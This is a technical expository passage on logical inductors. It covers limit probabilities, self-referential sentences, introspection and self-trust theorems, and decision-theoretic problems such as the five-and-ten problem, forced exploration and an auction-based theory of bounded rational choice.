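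The proof adds one trader to TradingFirm without limiting its budget. Suppose the target for "the first bit is 1" is 0.70. At price p, the trader orders 0.70 − p shares. At 0.50 it buys a fifth of a share, gaining 10 cents if the bit is 1 and losing 10 cents if the bit is 0. Under the target probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, its average gain is 4 cents. The average gain is positive at every price except 0.70, where the trader orders nothing.

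MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain within a dollar, and the other traders can lose at most 2 dollars, so this trader can never gain more than 3 dollars, whatever the bit is. Its weighted average is never negative, so it can't lose more than 7 dollars. These losses are too small to fund another trader's unlimited gains, so the prices still meet the criterion. If the price settled at 0.50, the trader would keep gaining about 10 cents a day in the worlds where the bit is 1, and would soon pass 3 dollars. The price must therefore settle at 0.70. The theorem's author believed this was the first logical inductor with a known limit probability for a particular open sentence.

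The method also works for an inductor over Peano arithmetic. A target of 0.99 for the consistency of Peano arithmetic gives a limit probability of 0.99, and a target of 0.01 gives 0.01. Both inductors meet the standard, and both learn that no contradiction appears within any computable length.

The limits do not include every measure. Each inductor is a program, so there are only countably many limits, but there are uncountably many measures. The limits are not even dense if closeness means giving nearly the same probability to every set of strings, including sets that depend on infinitely many bits. For example, the measure that gives probability 1 to a single infinite string that is not limit-computable is far from every limit, because every limit gives that string probability 0. If a limit gave the string positive probability, the string would have more than half the weight among strings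 that share a long enough beginning with it. Each of its later bits would then have the majority of the weight, and the inductor's prices would approach those weights, so the string would be limit-computable.

### Is the freedom a defect?

The inductor with a limit of 0.01 seems to be making a mistake. Mathematicians have used the Peano axioms for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and ZFC proves that there is none. Anyone who takes this as good evidence will want a standard of rationality that rules out a probability of 0.01.

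Even so, this inductor assigns little probability to anyone finding a contradiction, because it gives almost all its weight to contradictions of nonstandard length. No proof will ever show that it was wrong. Other standards leave similar freedom. The Dutch book argument allows any coherent prior, and Solomonoff's predictor depends on the choice of programming language. As observations accumulate, the choice of inductor matters less, because every limit dominates M and so learns any computable pattern. *Universal inductors* lists as an open question whether any two limits must dominate each other. If they must, the probabilities they give to any string can differ by at most a fixed factor.

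No such data arrive for a question like consistency, and the gap between 0.01 and 0.99 never closes. Averaging the two inductors to settle the matter is unsafe, because *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that an average of two inductors can fail the criterion.

The freedom seems right for a symbol like b₁ that the axioms never mention and nobody has observed. There is no reason to require one particular probability for it. Consistency is different, because people who ask about it mean proofs of ordinary length, and whether any of those reaches a contradiction has a definite answer. The criterion treats the two sentences alike because it constrains probabilities only through what has been proved, and neither sentence is ever proved. This is a weakness, although the argument against Gaifman's condition shows that no computable method with a coherent limit could avoid it for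 every sentence.

A user can settle any one of these sentences by adding an axiom. One who is confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, for example, can add that, and every inductor for the new axioms will give it a limit probability of 1. But the new axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so the user would have to add another axiom for that, and then another for the theory that results.

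## A sentence about its own probability, and trust in later beliefs

Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and a logical inductor has a similar difficulty reasoning about itself. Its prices come from a program, and arithmetic can describe any program, so some of the sentences it must price are about its own prices. One is a version of the sentence χ from the first section, "today's price of this sentence is below 0.80".

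### Why exact self-knowledge fails

Suppose a reasoner always knows its own prices exactly and draws the obvious conclusions from them. If it prices χ at 0.75, it knows that the price is below 0.80, so it knows that χ is true and should price it at 1. But at a price of 1, χ is false and the price should be 0, and at 0, χ is true again. No price is right for this reasoner, because any price below 0.80 makes χ true and any price of 0.80 or above makes it false.

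*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) contains a short proof that the problem arises from very few assumptions. The proof uses a sentence λ that is true exactly when its own probability is not 1. It assumes that everything the axioms prove has probability 1, that probabilities respect simple logical steps, and that if a sentence has probability 1, so does the claim that it has probability 1.

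λ is true exactly when it does not have probability 1. Suppose λ has probability 1. Then "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1. This claim provably implies that λ is false, so "λ is false" has probability 1 too. A sentence and its negation cannot both have probability 1, so λ does not have probability 1. But this proves λ, so its probability must be 1 after all.

The contradiction arises when the assumption about self-knowledge is an axiom, so that anything it helps to prove gets probability 1. The paper points out that the assumption might still be true of some probabilities that meet the other conditions.

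### How trading pushes the price to 0.80

A logical inductor gets a new version of the sentence every day. The version for day n, χₙ, is true exactly when the inductor's price for χₙ on that day is below 0.80. Once day n is over, running the program that sets the prices shows whether χₙ is true, so the deductive process eventually proves or refutes it.

One trader buys nothing at 0.80 or above. As the price falls from 0.80 to 0.78, its order rises evenly from zero to one share, and it then waits for the proof before buying again. It buys only when the price is below 0.80, so every sentence it buys is true. At a price of 0.75, it gains 25 cents. If the price were below 0.78 on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. Another trader sells above 0.80, where every sentence it sells is false.

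Both traders place small orders and make little profit when the price is near 0.80. At 0.7999, the buyer orders only 0.005 of a share and gains a tenth of a cent. The price can therefore stay near 0.80 without giving either trader unlimited profits, as long as it approaches 0.80 fast enough.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result paradox resistance. Let p be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and let the axioms prove for every n that χₙ is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then

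Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

The price cannot always approach 0.80 from the same side. If it were exactly 0.80 every day, every χₙ would be false, and a trader selling shares would keep 80 cents on each. If it were always slightly below 0.80, every χₙ would be true, and a buyer would gain about 20 cents on each. By the unbiasedness theorem, the fraction of true sentences among the first n must keep returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent. Whenever it does, the price has been slightly below 0.80 on about four-fifths of the days so far.

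Traders can't pick out those days and bet on them because of the limits on computing time and on sudden changes in their orders. A share in χₙ is in effect a bet on which side of 0.80 the price will land, and 80 cents is a fair price for a bet that wins four times in five.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at 10 tomorrow morning. If you become confident that you will, your probability rises above 80 per cent and the claim looks false. If you become confident that you won't, it falls below 80 per cent and the claim looks true. Your probability ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell what the scanner will show.

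The uncertainty about χₙ is temporary. The sentence concerns only its own price on day n, so its price can later move to 1 or 0 without changing whether χₙ is true.

### Introspection within a margin

For most sentences, a logical inductor does learn what its own prices are. The introspection theorem covers any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and any two bounds, such as 0.60 and 0.70. Choose efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

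- if 0.60 + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.70 − δₙ, then Pₙ("0.60 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.70") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) ≤ 0.60 − δₙ or Pₙ(φₙ) ≥ 0.70 + δₙ, then Pₙ("0.60 < Pₙ(φₙ) < 0.70") < εₙ.

If the margin is 1/n, it is 0.001 on day 1,000. If the price of φₙ that day is 0.65, the inductor's price for the claim that φₙ's price lies between 0.60 and 0.70 is within εₙ of 1. If the price of φₙ is 0.75, the claim's price is within εₙ of 0. If the price of φₙ is 0.6995, the theorem guarantees nothing, because 0.6995 is within 0.001 of 0.70. We can choose how fast the margin shrinks, but the theorem gives no formula for the errors εₙ, which may still be large on day 1,000.

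The margin exists because a trader that bets on such claims has to increase its order gradually from zero as the price of φₙ moves away from a bound. If the price of the paradoxical sentence χₙ were 0.70 on infinitely many days, the inductor would have to become nearly certain on those days that the price was below 0.80. But that claim is χₙ itself, so its price would have to be near 1 instead of 0.70. Only prices within the margin around 0.80 avoid this conflict.

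The idea that someone who knows a thing also knows that they know it goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure that a good reasoner needs this property, since people may know things without noticing that they do, and it's unclear how many levels of knowing about knowing to require. Their theorem can be applied repeatedly to claims about prices, so it covers any fixed number of levels, but only for large n.

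### The expected value of an unknown number

To ask what an inductor expects its later prices to be, we need a way to estimate numbers as well as sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that, provably from the axioms, exactly one number satisfies. They mostly use numbers between 0 and 1. One example is the number that is 1 if there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, and 0 otherwise. Another is the output of a slow program on the input 7, if the program always outputs a fraction between 0 and 1. (A later section treats an agent's utilities as numbers of this type.)

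The inductor's expectation of such a number X on day n is the average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")].

Take n = 4, and suppose the inductor has these prices on day 4:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| X > 0 | 0.96 |
| X > 0.25 | 0.80 |
| X > 0.50 | 0.44 |
| X > 0.75 | 0.20 |

The prices add up to 2.40, so the expectation is 2.40/4, or 0.60.

Suppose the inductor knows that X is exactly 0.60. It then assigns probability 1 to the first three sentences and 0 to the last, so the expectation, which is the average of the four, is 0.75. The formula rounds a known value up to the next multiple of 1/n. With n = 4 this can add nearly 0.25, but on day 1,000 it adds less than 0.001.

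The average of n prices always lies between 0 and 1, even when the prices are incoherent, as an inductor's early prices can be. A more familiar method divides the range into intervals, multiplies each interval's price by a value in that interval, and adds the results. With incoherent prices, this can give an impossible expectation. For example, an inductor might price both "X is above 0.50 and at most 0.75" and "X is above 0.75" at 0.90. Using the lower end of each interval, the expectation would be at least 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.90, or 1.125, although X cannot exceed 1.

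Expectations converge, as prices do. They are also linear in the long run. For example, if the axioms prove for every n that Zₙ is the average of Xₙ and Yₙ, the expectation of Zₙ on day n gets close to the average of the expectations of Xₙ and Yₙ on that day. For a number that is 1 if a sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false, each of the n claims in the formula is equivalent to φ, so the expectation gets close to the price of φ.

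### What the inductor expects to believe later

A price on a future day is also a number between 0 and 1 that a formula defines, so the inductor has an expectation of it. Let f(n) be a later day than n, such as day 2n or day 2ⁿ. A program must be able to calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)"),

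where ≈ means that the difference shrinks to 0 as n grows. They call this no expected net update. If the inductor's prices make it equally likely that the later price will be 0.90 or 0.30, today's price must be about 0.60. The same is true of expectations: today's expectation of a number is close to today's expectation of the later expectation.

A Bayesian reasoner has this property from the start. In the earlier example with a prior over H and E, H had probability 0.50. Observing E, which had probability 0.30, would raise the probability of H to two thirds, and finding E false would lower it to three sevenths. The average of these, weighted by 0.30 and 0.70, is 0.50. The property holds because the prior is complete and coherent, and a logical inductor doesn't have such a prior.

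For a logical inductor, the property comes from trading. Suppose φₙ costs 0.50 today, but the inductor's expectation of its later price is 0.60. This expectation is the price of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each claim "the later price is above i/n". A trader buys a share of φₙ for 0.50 and sells the bundle for 0.60. If the price of φₙ on day f(n) is 0.90, the bundle also costs about 0.90 by then, because the inductor has learned to estimate its own current price accurately. The trader sells the share, buys back the bundle and keeps about 0.10. It would have kept about the same amount if the later price had been 0.30. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could exploit the market.

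The property rules out expecting a price to move in a particular direction, but a price that stays at 0.60 forever satisfies it as well as one that moves to the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a conditional result, which they call self-trust. Roughly, the probability of φ, given that its later price will be above 0.95, is at least about 0.95, even if φ looks unlikely today.

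The exact statement uses a gradual weight w instead of a sharp condition. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or lower, rises evenly with the price above p, and is 1 from p + δₙ upwards, where δₙ again shrinks to 0. Counting φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is that

Eₙ(φₙ × w) ≥ p × Eₙ(w),

apart from an error that shrinks to 0. Suppose φₙ costs 0.20 today, p is 0.95 and the expected weight is 0.10. Then the expectation of φₙ × w must be at least about 0.095. Nearly half of today's price comes from the cases in which the inductor will later be almost certain of φₙ.

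If the expected weight shrinks to 0, both sides do too, and the theorem no longer constrains the conditional probability. So it gives no guarantee about changes of mind to which the inductor assigns probabilities approaching 0.

The gradual weight also allows for cases in which it would be a mistake to defer to the later price. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 0.50". If the later price is exactly 0.50, φₙ is false, so an inductor that has learned the pattern gives φₙ a probability near 0 conditional on that price. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 0.50, on one side or the other, the conditional probability is about 0.50.

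### Relying on conclusions not yet reached

A logical inductor never finishes, and no method can identify the day on which a price has come close to its limit. The theorems on later beliefs partly justify relying on a current price, even though a better one may always come later. Today's price already reflects whatever the inductor can foresee about its later prices, and the inductor can make plans that depend on what it will later conclude.

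Suppose an agent uses an inductor's expectations to value a bundle of goods that costs 70 cents. Its later estimate has a 40 per cent chance of being 90 cents and a 60 per cent chance of being 50 cents. Today's estimate is therefore 66 cents, and buying now would lose 4 cents on average. If the agent instead waits and buys only if the later estimate is 90 cents, it gains an average of 0.40 × 20 cents, or 8 cents, assuming that thinking costs nothing.

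The calculation assumes that the bundle is worth 90 cents on average in the cases where the later estimate is 90. A reasoner without self-trust could not assume this, because it might expect to be convinced later and still regard the conviction as a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the result that the plan needs. If w is a weight that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n), then today's expectation of w times Xₙ is close to today's expectation of w times the later estimate of Xₙ.

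This trust is not evidence that the later beliefs are correct. The two inductors in the previous section settled at 0.01 and 0.99 for the consistency of Peano arithmetic, and the theorems apply to both. Each comes to expect its later price to be close to its current one.

The theorems also hold only asymptotically, and they don't specify a date after which the errors are small. They apply only to later prices of the same program, not to those of a version that someone has altered.

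Trust in later beliefs also falls short of trust in later actions. A gambler may be confident of calculating the odds correctly tomorrow and still leave the bank card at home, because tomorrow's gambler may want to keep playing. An inductor only prices sentences. It has no goals and chooses nothing, so whether an agent built around it should approve of what it will later do is a separate question. (The next section looks at an agent that chooses by conditional prices.)

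Researchers who study tiling ask when an agent would leave its decisions to a successor that reasons as it does. Demski notes in *Understanding Trust* that this work has mainly considered agents that rely on logical proof, for which Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle. By that theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", it already proves φ. An agent that could prove that conditional for every φ, and so trust all its successor's proofs, could therefore prove anything, including 0 = 1. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so agents that use probabilities may do better. Demski thinks tiling theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice.

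### Probabilistic reflection and a possible theory of choice

Before logical inductors existed, researchers found a way to assign probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result, by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They started from Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true. One common response is to discuss truth only in a separate language. Another is to treat some sentences as neither true nor false, but then the language cannot express which sentences these are, and there may be a great many of them.

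Christiano and his co-authors showed that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function P, even though it can't contain one for truth. Their condition is that whenever a < P(φ) < b, the claim "a < P(φ) < b" has probability 1. For χ, the claim that P(χ) is below 0.80, this forces P(χ) to be exactly 0.80. If P(χ) were 0.75, for example, the condition would require χ to have probability 1, a contradiction. At 0.80, P gives probability 1 to the claim that P(χ) lies in any given range around 0.80, such as 0.7999 to 0.8001. But it still gives χ probability 0.80, so the remaining uncertainty is about whether P(χ) is below 0.80 by an amount smaller than any positive fraction.

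Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such a P exists, but P can't be computed, because it is coherent and no program can generate coherent probabilities for a theory as strong as arithmetic. A logical inductor is computable and only approaches this kind of self-knowledge, with margins and errors that shrink over time.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that, in the 2013 approach, P cannot assign positive probability to the claim that it is both coherent and satisfies a version of the condition stated in its own language. P can still satisfy the original condition, which we state from outside P, while assigning probability 1 to its own coherence.

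In 2026 a researcher working on logical induction discussed a suggestion to return to the older 2013 approach for a theory of choice. On one view, an agent experiences itself as choosing because it doesn't yet know where its own reasoning will lead. A logical inductor's prices settle, so this uncertainty would fade, and an agent built on it would have less and less to choose as it approached its limit. By contrast, the P of the 2013 result always keeps a tiny uncertainty about itself.

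The fixed-point theorem also allows many solutions. For example, the sentence "this sentence has a probability above 0.50" is true if its probability is 1 and false if its probability is 0, so both probabilities are accurate. A person's belief that they will get up at seven can be similar, if they get up because they believe they will. Accuracy doesn't decide between the solutions, which leaves room for a choice. The suggestion is at an early stage and doesn't yet include a rule for which solution an agent should pick.

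## Five dollars or ten: choosing by conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm that forms beliefs but does not act. The simplest agent built on it works out the utility it expects if it takes each possible action, then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose this agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars every day, and its utility is the amount it gets. It should take the 10, but Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that with some logical inductors the agent ends up taking the 5 every day, forever.

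### A claim that the agent never tests

The agent's expectations are conditional on its own actions, and a conditional probability is a ratio of two prices. The probability that the ten yields nothing, given that the agent takes it, is

P("the agent takes the ten and gets nothing") / P("the agent takes the ten").

If these prices are 0.009 and 0.010, the ratio is 0.90. The agent then gives only a 10 per cent chance that the ten pays 10 dollars, so it expects 1 dollar from the ten and 5 from the five, and it takes the five.

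A trader can bet on this ratio by combining ordinary shares. At these prices, it buys one share of "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing" for 0.9 cents and sells 0.9 of a share of "the agent takes the ten" for 0.9 cents, so the bet costs nothing to place.

| What happens | Trader's gain |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the five | $0.00 |
| The agent takes the ten and gets nothing | $0.10 |
| The agent takes the ten and gets $10 | −$0.90 |

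The trader's claim is false, but the bet loses money only if the agent takes the ten. As long as the trader's bet sets the price, the agent takes the five, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bet the next day.

Other traders can't profit much from the error either. Since the agent never takes the ten, both prices must approach 0, but their ratio can stay at 0.90 as they fall. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n and the other sentence costs nine tenths of that. Someone who sells a share of each every day earns less than 2 dollars in total. Selling many more shares would earn more but risk huge losses in the worlds that stay plausible until the day's result is on the list of proofs. A trader who bets on the ratio, claiming correctly that the ten pays 10 dollars, never wins anything because the agent never takes the ten.

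The order of the traders matters here. Garrabrant used a construction similar to the 2016 algorithm, except that one trader starts with most of the money. In the 2016 algorithm, a trader's weight halves with each place on the list, so the first trader has about 524,000 times the weight of the twentieth if their budgets are equal. A trader whose orders dominate largely determines the prices. This usually does little lasting harm, because an early trader that bets on false claims loses its money as the proofs come in, but in this case no proof ever makes the trader lose money.

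The result shows that some logical inductors fail this way. It doesn't show that all of them do, or how common the failure would be.

This example also has its own fix. Since the utility is by definition the amount taken, the axioms prove that taking the ten yields 10 dollars. If an inductor's prices were always consistent with propositional logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved, the false claim would have a price of 0 and the agent would take the ten. But this works only when a proof about the payoff is available in time, and the example stands in for harder decisions, in which the agent has to learn the results of its actions from experience.

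Agents that reason by proof have a similar problem. If such an agent can prove that it will take the five dollars, it can also prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing", because in logic a conditional is true whenever its first half is false.

### Taking the ten at random

The standard remedy is forced exploration. On 1 day in 100, picked at random, the agent ignores its expectations and tosses a coin to choose between the five and the ten. It now takes the ten on 1 day in 200 on average, and the trader loses 90 cents each time.

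If the trader can afford to lose 9 dollars, its money lasts for about ten of these losses, or 2,000 days. Meanwhile the agent misses out on nearly 5 dollars a day, about 10,000 dollars in all. Once the trader's money is gone, other traders can correct the price, and the agent takes the ten on every ordinary day. The coin still makes it take the five on 1 day in 200, which costs 5 dollars each time, or an average of 2.5 cents a day.

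The agent has to actually take the ten. Adding rich traders who keep the price of "the agent takes the ten" high would not help, because the trader backing the false claim loses nothing on any day the agent takes the five, whatever the prices were.

Garrabrant described an agent that explores without flipping a coin. It takes the five whenever the price of "the agent takes the five" is below some small number ε, and does the same for the ten. This makes its choice resemble the paradoxical sentence χ of the previous section. If traders expect the agent to take the ten, the price of "the agent takes the five" falls below ε and the agent takes the five. That price therefore stays near ε, and no trader can predict the days on which the agent takes the five. In the long run, the share of such days keeps returning to ε or less. Agents that search for proofs have an equivalent, the chicken rule,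 under which they take any action they can prove they won't take.

Exploring less and less often would reduce the cost. An agent that tosses its coin with probability 1/n on day n still does so infinitely often. Once it has learned that the ten is better, exploring at this rate costs about 36 dollars over the first million days, compared with 25,000 dollars at the constant rate. But the agent tosses its coin on only about 14 of those days. A trader with 9 dollars to lose could keep the agent taking the five for about 270 million days.

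### When one mistake is fatal

Suppose one of the agent's two options would destroy it. If the agent chooses by coin toss on 1 day in 100, it has a 1/200 chance of picking that option each day and about a 16 per cent chance of surviving a year. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem with exploration for an agent that makes many different decisions.

Exploring less often does not solve the problem. If the agent never stops making random choices, it will almost certainly take the fatal option eventually. To have any real chance of never taking it, the agent must explore so rarely that its random choices eventually stop, and then a false claim about some harmless option can remain uncorrected. An agent that learns about actions only by trying them can't have both safety and a guarantee of finding the best action. To have both, it would need another source of knowledge about the dangerous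 option, such as a proof or someone else's experience.

### When others predict the agent

Garrabrant thought another problem was bigger. An exploring agent can take an action either because it expects that action to turn out best or because the coin flip selected it, and the consequences may differ between the two cases if someone else is predicting the agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the agent starts by cooperating with an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's random defections, so it cooperates on those days and the agent does very well. The agent learns that it does better by defecting. It defects more often, the opponent comes to expect that, and both end up defecting.

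In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent again chooses between 5 and 10 dollars, but it also gets a bonus of 100 dollars multiplied by that day's price of "the agent takes the five". On 1 day in 100, the choice is decided by a coin toss. An agent that takes the five on all other days makes about 104.50 dollars on each of them, while one that takes the ten makes about 10.50. The price doesn't depend on how the coin falls, so on coin-toss days the bonus is the same either way and the ten pays 5 dollars more. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and loses nearly all of the bonus.

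This is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people for passing up a smaller sum. Philosophers disagree about what to do, and some would say the agent is right to take the ten, since the price is already fixed when it chooses. Even so, the agent does far worse than one that takes the five, and it learns to take the ten through exploration.

A predictor that also foresaw the coin tosses would remove the difficulty, but Garrabrant gives a case in which this is not enough. The agent learns a random bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor doesn't know. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus of 100 dollars times the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five if the bit were 0. An agent that takes the five on 0 and the ten on 1 gets 5 or 110 dollars, an average of 57.50. The learning agent takes the ten either way and averages about 10 dollars, because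 there is no bonus to win when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would do on 0.

People who keep secrets face the same problem. Refusing to answer a question protects a secret only if they would also refuse when they had nothing to hide, and in those cases refusing hurts them without protecting anything. A Bayesian agent can solve this by going back to its prior and choosing a rule for both bits at once. A logical inductor has no complete prior to go back to, and in 2017 Garrabrant knew of no way to combine this solution with logical uncertainty.

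### An auction for decisions

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches another design, an agent that learns from what earlier agents in the same series did and from what various traders predicted. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, presents a more complete theory that does not use conditional probabilities.

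In their setting, the agent chooses each day from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it is about to get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given. Each day, a hypothesis likewise gives a recommended option and a promised reward.

To count as rational, an agent must meet two conditions. One is that it does not overestimate: over the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average. The other, called coverage, concerns every hypothesis in some chosen class, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent gathers this evidence on test days, when it does what the hypothesis recommends. Let rₜ be the reward on day t and hₜ the hypothesis's promise.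 The sum of

rₜ − hₜ

over the test days so far must fall without limit, as measured on the days when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. In other words, the hypothesis must keep breaking its promises.

In the choice between five and ten dollars, 10 dollars counts as a reward of 1 and 5 dollars as 0.50. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and promises a reward of 1. Taking the ten yields exactly that reward, so the hypothesis's sum stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. Its promise can therefore exceed the agent's own estimate on only finitely many days, and from some day on the estimate must be 1. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must also approach 1, which requires taking the ten on nearly all days.

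The claim that taking the ten yields nothing does not influence this agent. A hypothesis can influence the agent only by predicting a high reward, and the agent then finds out whether the prediction was correct.

The algorithm that meets the criterion holds an auction every day. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a daily allowance. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity, so even one with a terrible record eventually gets another chance. But the total allowance paid out per day shrinks towards 0.

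In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld explained that hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, so the agent ends up following the highest bidder among those that keep their promises. If enough hypotheses can work out that the choice is between rewards of 5 and 10, one of them will bid the full 10 and make no profit, as in any market with enough competition.

The order of the hypotheses still matters. One allowance the paper suggests gives hypothesis i a sum of 1/(n × i²) on day n. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends the five and promises 0.50, hypothesis 3 recommends the ten and promises 1, and no others interfere. After 51 days, hypothesis 3 has slightly more than 0.50. It wins the next auction, pays about 0.50, receives 1, and can bid the full 1 from then on. If it were number 10 on the list instead, it would have to wait about 3 × 10²¹ days. Dividing by the square root of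 n instead of n would cut this to about 660 days, but would also give bad hypotheses more money to waste. A bad order can therefore keep this agent on the five for an extremely long time, but not forever.

### What the theory proves

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* shows that such an agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If each hypothesis takes a number of steps proportional to g(t) on day t, the agent can run in g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. Time proportional to g(t) is generally not enough. If it were, some hypothesis in the class could calculate the agent's choice, always recommend something else and promise 1, and the agent would never test it.

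The other theorems set lower limits on what the agent earns. If some option is sure to pay at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, and a hypothesis can identify that option and amount in time, the agent's long-run average is at least that amount. Suppose one option pays 0.50 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with perfect knowledge of itself could not settle on either. If it knew it would choose the certain option, it would want to switch, and once it knew it would switch, it would want to switch back. Because of the lower limit, the inductive agent learns to take the 0.50 on nearly all days.

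A similar theorem covers payoffs that look random to the agent. Suppose it can either take a known amount or bet on the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1. If the agent can't predict these digits, it learns to bet when the known amount is below 0.50 and to take the known amount when it is above.

The theory also handles some problems involving predictors better than the usual standard in research on learning to choose, which is to minimise regret. Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned if the payoffs had stayed the same. Suppose that option A pays 0.25 plus half the agent's probability of choosing A, and that option B pays more than A by a quarter of that probability. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has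 no regret but earns 0.25, so minimising regret means earning a third as much.

In Newcomb's problem, the new theory's agents learn to pass up the smaller sum. The guarantee requires that an agent actually receive the larger sum whenever it passes up the smaller one. If the predictor could not foresee which days the agent would use for testing, a problem like Garrabrant's could return.

The last main theorem concerns two such agents playing a game. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 0.60 if both cooperate and 0.20 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each agent can secure 0.20 by defecting. By the theorem, the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than 0.20, including steady cooperation. In the proof, the agents coordinate their tests. When one tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the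 other defects too, so the hypothesis earns only 0.20, less than promised. Cooperation is therefore possible between agents built to fit each other, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it from agents built separately, since it also allows them to defect almost all the time.

### What it gives up

The auction produces only a choice and an estimate of that choice's reward, so unlike a logical inductor, it produces no beliefs about theorems or about options that nobody recommends. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* leaves open whether a modified criterion could restore the coherence of a logical inductor. Its authors conjecture that a logical inductor with forced exploration could be used to build one of their agents.

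The theory does not protect the agent from fatal options. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for a deadly option, the agent must test that hypothesis infinitely many times, as it would any other. The agent avoids an experiment only if no hypothesis predicts a high reward for it.

The agent also cares only about today's reward, and extending the auction to plans that take several days is difficult. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, which is 15 after heads and 5 after tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the right to this reward. But if the rules force it to sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, a rival can wait for heads and then buy the right for 11. The sensible bidder then gets 11 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 8, so it stops bidding 10 even if the action is the best one available. If the rules don't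 force a sale, a bidder that starts out rich can buy up rewards far into the future and use the income to keep better bidders out.

### Trader order as a preference

In 2026 a researcher proposed a different reading of the agent that always takes the five. On this reading, the agent strongly prefers the five, and a utility function that ranks the ten higher does not describe it. The preference comes from the order of the traders, and anyone who wants a different agent can change the order. Since the criterion allows any order, equally rational inductors could have different characters.

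A reviewer of the proposal objected that it recognises only preferences that show in behaviour. The researcher replied that if preferences are a tool for predicting actions, there are no other preferences. If the agent were somehow drawn to the ten dollars, a wealthy trader would be pushing up the probability that it takes the ten, and this trader might eventually win.

Exploration gives a reason to reject this reading. Someone who really prefers the five will still prefer it after learning that the ten pays 10 dollars. This agent switches to the ten once enough random days have bankrupted the trader, even though its utility function hasn't changed. The order of the traders gave it a false belief about the ten, and the belief lasted because nothing tested it.

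The proposal is more convincing for questions that no test can settle. Suppose two agents use the inductors described earlier, whose extra traders pull the probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent to 0.01 in one and 0.99 in the other. The agents could act differently forever, because their starting biases last as preferences would. But such a bias isn't a complete set of preferences, since an agent also needs a utility function to choose actions based on its beliefs.

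The same researcher worried, as described in the previous section, that such an agent would have less and less to choose as its beliefs settled. Convergence alone does not imply this, because prices converge for each sentence separately and each day's choice is a new sentence. Garrabrant's agent that explores without a coin never becomes certain that it will take the ten, since the price of "the agent takes the five" stays near ε on each new day.

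An agent may also be able to choose an action while certain that it will take it. A person can be sure that they won't drink bleach tonight because they know what it would do to them. But certainty does cause trouble for an agent that uses conditional prices. As the price of an action approaches 0, the expected utility of taking it depends on the ratio of two prices that are both approaching 0. The agent may then be certain that it will avoid the action without having good evidence that the action is worse.

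## A button that must be pressed some day: utility without a computable utility function

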